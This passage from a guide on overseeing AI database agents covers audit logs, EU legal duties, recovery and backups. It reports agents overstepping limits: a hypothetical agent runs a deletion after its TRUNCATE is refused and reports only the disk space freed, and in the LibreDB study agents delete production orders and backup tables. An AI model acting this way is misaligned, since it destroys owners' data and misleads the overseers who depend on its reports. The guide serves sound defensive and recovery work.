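- a break in the hash chain, or database activity with no entries in the agent's log

Alerts catch only the problems somebody anticipated, so a reviewer should also read the records of a few randomly chosen tasks each week, from the instruction to the final state. The reviewer may find, for example, that the agent treats "archive" as permission to delete, even though each deletion was approved and removed the expected number of rows.

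The log is most useful after a loss. In a hypothetical case, support staff discover on Monday that 1,150 delivered orders are missing. An investigator first copies the logs so that later work can't overwrite them, then searches for deletions from the orders table. She finds one from Sunday at 02:14:09 that removed 1,150 rows. Using its task number, she finds an instruction to free disk space and a refused TRUNCATE from 18 seconds earlier. Nobody had approved the deletion, because the company let this agent delete old records and report afterwards. The agent had reported only that it freed 4 GB. The investigator now knows which account to suspend and when the data was last intact. She also finds that the same instruction ran that weekend on two other databases, which nobody had thought to check.

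### Who must answer under EU law

Three EU laws may require a company to keep records of what its agent did or to report a loss. All three place these duties on organisations and their managers, so a company can't answer a regulator by blaming its agent.

| Law | When it applies | Who must answer | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | The AI system is high-risk | The provider, which supplies the system | Build in logging and human oversight |
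| AI Act, Article 26 | The AI system is high-risk | The deployer, which uses the system | Supervise it, keep its logs and report serious incidents |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The company handles personal data | The controller, which decides why and how to use the data | Protect the data and report certain losses |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | The company is a financial firm covered by the law | The firm, with its management body ultimately responsible | Manage technology risks and report major incidents |

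### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires systems classed as high-risk to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum fields only for certain biometric identification systems, so a company that wants a list for a database agent has to write its own.

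Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to recognise automation bias, override or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The opening of the article, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the system supplied to the deployer to be designed to make this possible.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

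*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A system on the market or in service before that date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems intended for their use comply.

### Why most database agents fall outside the high-risk rules

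The Annex III entry closest to database work concerns critical infrastructure. According to a summary by the Austrian regulator RTR, it covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that clears test data for a furniture shop falls outside this entry because the shop isn't critical infrastructure and the agent has no safety function.

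Many operational tools are exempt, even inside critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre as high-risk, but not systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load. The 2026 regulation supports this distinction by excluding AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation and similar purposes, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

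That exception could matter to a water company whose agent manages the database behind its pressure controls. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the draft guidelines as a narrow gateway, because a system must meet all of several conditions. The Commission's examples also refer to draft guidelines, so a company near the boundary should check the final version. Annex III also covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. An agent that tunes a recruitment database isn't high-risk merely because of what the database holds, but one that ranks the applicants in it may well be.

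### Lost personal data and financial firms

The GDPR applies whether or not the AI is high-risk. It defines a personal data breach to include the accidental destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, so an agent can cause one by deleting customers' records. Article 33 requires the controller to notify its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The controller must also document every breach, including those it doesn't have to report. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the controller to tell them too.

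In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting notification to high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version is in force. A processor, which handles data on another company's behalf, must tell that company (the controller) about a breach without undue delay. If a software firm like PocketOS held renters' details for European car rental companies, it would probably be a processor for that data, and the rental companies would have to decide whether to notify.

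DORA requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU to manage their technology risks and report major incidents to their regulator. A firm remains responsible for both when it hires a supplier to run its database agents. Article 26 of the AI Act requires financial institutions that deploy high-risk AI to keep its logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

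A company may need its supplier's records to meet these deadlines. Crane waited more than 30 hours for an answer from Railway, which would have used up over 40% of a 72-hour limit. A company's contract should therefore require the supplier to hand over the relevant logs within hours and to name someone who can answer questions at the weekend.

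## Recovering from a wrong change

In the hypothetical case of the 1,150 missing orders, the agent deleted them at 02:14:09 on Sunday. Suppose support staff noticed at nine on Monday morning. Restoring the whole database to 02:14:08 would bring those orders back, but it would also erase almost 31 hours of new ones. A hasty recovery can cost more than the original mistake, so a team should agree on the order of work beforehand:

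1. Stop the agent, cancel its queued commands, and pause any other agent that might react to the damage. Abdelwahab warns that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake, and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it.
2. Revoke its credentials and end its open sessions, which may outlast the password. Replace any other password it could have read.
3. Preserve the logs, and suspend the jobs that delete old logs and backups. If the database's files are damaged, copy them before restarting the server.
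4. Compare the actual state of the data with the expected state.
5. Choose a recovery method.
6. Restore the data beside the live system, not over it.
7. Verify the restored data.
8. Reopen the service, gradually if possible.

Whether the company should keep taking orders during the recovery depends on the damage. It can keep selling while some old orders are missing, but if the agent has set the wrong prices, every new order adds to the problem, and the company should close the shop at step 1.

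### Finding the damage and choosing a method

For step 4, Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare the data rather than rely on the agent's report. A partial comparison can miss harmful changes, as their LibreDB study shows. In one task, the user asked the agent to get a nightly report working again after it kept failing because five orders had negative totals. In 19 of 612 trials, the agent deleted production orders that the study's main measure didn't cover, because that measure tracked only every 50th record. The researchers found these deletions by reading transcripts.

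| Damage | Method | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Some rows deleted or altered | Copy those rows from a restored copy into the live database | Somebody has to check what has changed since |
| Many tables wrong since a known moment | Replace the live database with a restored copy | Staff have to re-enter good changes made after that moment |
| A table dropped minutes ago | Use the database's own undo feature, if it has one | It covers only some commands, for a limited time |
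| A whole server or volume deleted | Use the provider's delayed deletion, or a backup stored elsewhere | The service is down until the restore finishes |

To recover the missing orders, the investigator restores a copy of the database as it stood at 02:14:08 and lists the orders that the live database lacks. She finds 1,162. The audit log shows that a colleague deleted 12 of them on Sunday afternoon at the customers' request, so she copies back only the other 1,150, then the items linked to them.

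Some suppliers restore data to a new location and keep the original. AWS's *RestoreDBInstanceToPointInTime* describes a command that creates a new database, leaving the damaged one available for comparison. Railway puts the restored data on a new volume and keeps the old one, but it deletes any backups newer than the one restored. A customer who picks a backup that is too old could therefore lose better ones, and should copy the data elsewhere before restoring.

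### Recovery point and recovery time

If a company backs up its database at 02:00 every night and an agent deletes the database's storage at 16:00, restoring the backup loses 14 hours of changes. This period of lost changes, called the recovery point, falls to about five minutes if the company also copies its log of changes to separate storage every five minutes and replays that log after restoring the backup. AWS uploads the logs of its hosted databases every five minutes.

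Recovery time depends largely on how much data the company has to copy. Copying 500 GB at 100 MB a second takes about 83 minutes, and the log replay can't start until that is done. AWS explains in a support article on slow restores that its service first restores the snapshot closest to the chosen time and then applies the logs. A deletion at 16:00 usually takes longer to recover from than one at 03:00 because there is more log to replay.

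| Step | Minutes (invented, except for the copying) |
|---|---|
| Notice the failure and reach an engineer | 30 |
| Find the cause and choose a backup | 25 |
| Copy 500 GB | 83 |
| Replay 60 GB of log at 50 MB a second | 20 |
| Check the data and reopen | 40 |
| Total | 198 |

Faster disks would help, but copying takes less than half of the 3 hours 18 minutes. A company that plans for 83 minutes will promise its customers a faster recovery than it can deliver.

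If the agent had only deleted rows, the server would still hold its log up to the last second, and the company could stop the replay just before the deletion. PostgreSQL can recover to any moment since the backup. According to Pigsty, a PostgreSQL distribution, recovery includes the target transaction by default. An administrator who enters the deletion's transaction number as the target will therefore restore the data and then delete it again, unless she marks the target as exclusive.

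Companies should check that the log exists before they plan to use it for recovery. According to Kaya and colleagues, MySQL keeps a suitable log by default, but MariaDB doesn't, and PostgreSQL doesn't archive its log until an administrator turns archiving on.

### Restores in the LibreDB study

Kaya and colleagues repeated their scripted mistakes on databases with the minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation. The PostgreSQL backup was a copy of the whole server plus the archived log. The MySQL and MariaDB backups were an export of the application's databases plus the log, and the SQLite backup was a copy of the database file.

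| Database | Permanent losses without a backup | Permanent losses with the minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 mistakes | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 mistakes | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 mistakes | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 mistakes | None |

Restoring the backups recovered every protected row that was lost, but didn't always undo other damage. One of the scripted mistakes created a new superuser. On PostgreSQL, the restore removed that account because the backup covered the whole server, including accounts. On MySQL and MariaDB, the superuser remained because the backup exported only the application's databases, which contain no accounts. A company could therefore recover all its orders and reopen with an unknown administrator still able to log in, so it should list every account first. Other kinds of backup on these two systems might have removed the account, but the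 study didn't test them.

These restores were easy because the researchers made each backup just after filling the database, did no ordinary work before the mistake, and restored the data either immediately or ten minutes later. The results show that the vendors' instructions work, but not how often a busy company would follow them successfully. The SQLite backup, for example, has no log to replay, so in real use restoring it would lose everything written since the copy was made.

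### Undo features inside the database

Some databases can undo certain destructive commands without a backup. Apache Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, unless an administrator has turned this off. In the LibreDB study, AI agents initially lost protected records in 62 of 432 out-of-the-box trials on Cassandra, but no trial still had losses after recovery. Cassandra doesn't take a snapshot before it deletes or updates individual rows. The only permanent loss in the main Cassandra trials came from an update, under least privilege.

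The snapshots are also on the same disk as the data. According to Cassandra's documentation, they are hard links, which are extra names for the same files, stored inside the table's own directory. Deleting the volume would destroy both the data and the snapshots. Snapshots also keep the disk space in use, so an agent that empties a table to free space may see that no space was freed and delete the snapshots next, if its permissions allow it.

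ClickHouse, a database for large-scale analysis, keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, and its UNDROP command can restore the table within that time. Somebody therefore has to notice an agent's mistake within eight minutes. ClickHouse extends the period to eight hours for one type of database in its cloud service. UNDROP can't reverse a command that emptied a table or deleted rows, so some losses in the LibreDB study's ClickHouse trials were permanent.

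The researchers added the recovery test for both systems after seeing their first results. They repeated each agent's commands and tried to undo them within seconds, so the test doesn't show how many dropped ClickHouse tables a real team would notice in time.

Snowflake, a hosted data warehouse, can also restore dropped tables. Within a retention period, a user can query a table as it stood at a chosen time or just before a particular statement, according to Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*. An investigator with the deletion's statement number from the log could read the missing rows this way without restoring anything.

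### Copies under another account

In more than half of the LibreDB study's trials where agents lost data under the default setup, the only loss was a backup copy stored beside the data. In most of these trials, the agent was following a list of tables to keep, but in 61 it was trying to free disk space, and the backup was the easiest thing to remove. An agent or a new employee can easily mistake a table called orders_backup for clutter.

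The safest backup is one that no production credential can delete. A company can keep it under a separate account, preferably with another provider, and allow production only to add new backups. Better still, the backup system can fetch the data through a read-only login, so that production holds no password for the backups. The company also needs a second copy of any encryption key stored elsewhere, because an encrypted backup is useless if its only key was on the deleted server.

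A replica is no substitute for a backup, because replication protects against a broken machine but not against a wrong command. *Backup and Recovery Strategy*, a draft page of Cassandra documentation, points out that replication copies accidental deletions to every replica in near real time.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake before the data is gone. Because of the PocketOS case, Railway extended its 48-hour delay from deletions made in its dashboard to those requested by programs. The lack of a delay had already caused trouble for a customer, who asked in *Postgress volume lost* for help with a volume deleted on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because a program had requested it. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups after the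 PocketOS case.

A 48-hour deletion delay may be too short. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on Friday, the delay ends at 17:00 on Sunday, 16 hours before the office opens at 09:00 on Monday. A company without weekend staff needs a longer delay or an alert that reaches somebody at home. Railway emails a restoration link when it queues a deletion, but that only helps if someone reads the email before the delay ends.

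A delay before deletion can also confuse whoever requested it. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that Railway's deletion commands returned success messages but had no effect. The commands had worked, but the volume stayed on the list for the 48 hours before deletion, so meirelon kept repeating the command. An agent could make the same mistake and then try a more drastic command, so the provider should mark such volumes as awaiting deletion.

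Railway's delay protects the volume but not the tables inside it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked for the same rescue as PocketOS after a command inside the database deleted a business's bookings, customers and financial records. According to the pinned reply, the volume was intact, and the command was, from Railway's side, a valid user action that it couldn't reverse without a backup. docrocket-mad had copied the database files before any restart and was trying to rebuild the data from the log.

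An administrator can delay a deletion by renaming the table and scheduling the drop for three months later. Any program that still uses the table fails at once, and she can fix that in seconds by restoring the old name. The table takes up disk space until it is dropped, and she can't use this method to postpone a deletion that privacy law requires.

### GitLab's backups in 2017

GitLab, which hosts software projects, permanently lost production data in 2017 through a human mistake. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), engineers were trying to repair a standby database that had fallen behind the main one. One of them set out to delete the standby's data directory but ran the command on the main server. The engineer stopped it after a second or two, when about 300 GB had already gone. GitLab had several possible sources for a restore:

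| Copy | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Standby server | Engineers had already wiped it during the repair |
| Daily backup | The storage was empty, because the backup program's version didn't match the database's and it stopped with an error |
| Disk snapshots | GitLab had not turned them on for database servers, because it assumed the other backups were enough |
| Daily snapshot for staging | Almost 24 hours old |
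| Manual snapshot | About six hours old; an engineer had made it to get fresh data for a test |

The daily backup had sent an email each time it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication. Nobody regularly tested the backups, because nobody was responsible for doing so.

GitLab restored the manual snapshot and lost about six hours of changes, including an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Copying the data took around 18 hours because the staging disks, chosen to save money, were limited to about 60 megabits a second. Disks at that speed can copy about 486 GB in 18 hours, close to the 500 GB in the invented case. Copying a similar amount of data can therefore take 83 minutes or most of a day, depending on the disks.

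The restored database needed further repairs. The staging process had removed webhooks, which are automatic messages to other systems, so engineers had to recover them from a second copy. They also raised the counters that number new records by 100,000, so that no new record would receive a number already used during the lost hours. Without that step at the furniture company, a new order could receive a number already emailed to another customer. GitLab stored code separately, so it could rebuild some lost projects in basic form, but without their discussions.

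GitLab decided to focus on improving recovery and making it obvious which server an engineer was using, rather than on blocking particular commands. That makes sense for engineers who need wide access to repair things. An agent with a narrow task doesn't need that access, so a company can restrict the agent as well as improve recovery.

### Restore drills

If GitLab had run a restore drill, it would have found its backup storage empty before it needed the backups. In a useful drill, someone who didn't write the recovery instructions follows them on a separate machine, using only the passwords that would be available in an emergency. They time each step, check the age of the newest order, compare totals with the accounts, and start the shop's software with outgoing messages turned off. They should do this without the AI agent's help, because the first step in a real recovery is to stop the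 agent.

*Backup and Recovery Strategy* suggests quarterly restore tests for databases that only add records for analysis. A database of orders, which changes all day, probably needs them more often. A program can restore the latest backup every night and count its rows. Between tests, an alarm should sound when no successful backup arrives on time. GitLab's alarm depended on an error message, so if the message didn't get through, a failed backup looked the same as a successful one.

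### What no restore can undo

A restore changes only what is in the database. It can't recall an email, return a payment, undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger, or reverse a decision that somebody based on wrong records. To offset these effects, a company needs compensating actions, such as a refund, a correction or an apology.

Suppose the furniture company has already charged the 60 Swedish orders that it wrongly included in the Norwegian price rise. The orders averaged £200, and the company overcharged by an average of £20 each, or £1,200 in total. Correcting the rows fixes the records, but the company still has to refund the money and send new invoices. Some customers may have cancelled and bought elsewhere, and a refund won't recover those sales.

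| Effect | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong email sent | Send a correction | Some people acted on the first email or never read the second |
| Payment taken in error | Refund it | Bank charges, and perhaps a bounced payment elsewhere |
| Personal data disclosed | Ask recipients to delete it, and warn the people affected | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone |
| Stock ordered on a wrong revenue figure | Cancel or resell it | Cancellation fees or unsold furniture |
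| Customer refused credit on wrong records | Review the decision | The purchase the customer couldn't make |

Compensating actions can go wrong too. If a refund program stops halfway and somebody starts it again, it may pay some customers twice. Each refund should have its own number so the payment provider can reject a repeat. A second wrong email to the same customers is harder to excuse than the first, so an agent can draft the corrections, but a person should approve them.

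Restoring a database can also repeat actions outside it. If the company restores its database to 15:55, it loses its records of the 40 payments it took between then and 16:00, and its software may charge those customers again. Before reopening, staff should hold back all outgoing payments and messages and compare the restored orders with the payment provider's records. GitLab's staging process similarly removed webhooks from copied databases so that they wouldn't go out by accident.

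### Errors found after the good backups have expired

A sudden deletion is easier to repair than damage that builds up slowly, because a company can usually find a backup from before the deletion. In a hypothetical case, an agent starts tidying delivery addresses on 1 March and removes the flat number from 20 of them a day. Each change looks harmless, and the couriers often find the right door anyway. The company discovers the fault 101 days later, on 10 June, when 2,020 addresses have been damaged. It keeps backups for only 35 days, so even the oldest one contains damaged addresses.

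The oldest backup, from 6 May, has the correct version of the 700 addresses that the agent damaged after that date. The other 1,320 damaged addresses are wrong in every backup. AWS's point-in-time restore is also limited, because it can only go back as many days as the customer's retention setting allows. Replacing the whole database with the May copy would lose five weeks of orders and still leave most of the damaged addresses wrong.

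The company has to rebuild those 1,320 addresses from other sources, such as old invoices, courier records and confirmation emails, and ask customers about the rest. It also has to check each one for later changes, so that it doesn't restore the old address of a customer who moved in April.

Keeping one backup a month for a year would have preserved most of the addresses. Twelve copies of a 500 GB database take up 6 TB, which many companies can afford, but each copy keeps personal data that customers may have asked the company to erase. Monthly copies would still miss an address that a customer added on 3 April and the agent damaged on 20 April. A database rule that saves the old value whenever the agent changes an address would preserve that address too, and would need very little space at 20 changes a day. The company would have to keep the old values for longer than an error is likely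 to go unnoticed, which may be a year or more if couriers can work around the wrong address.
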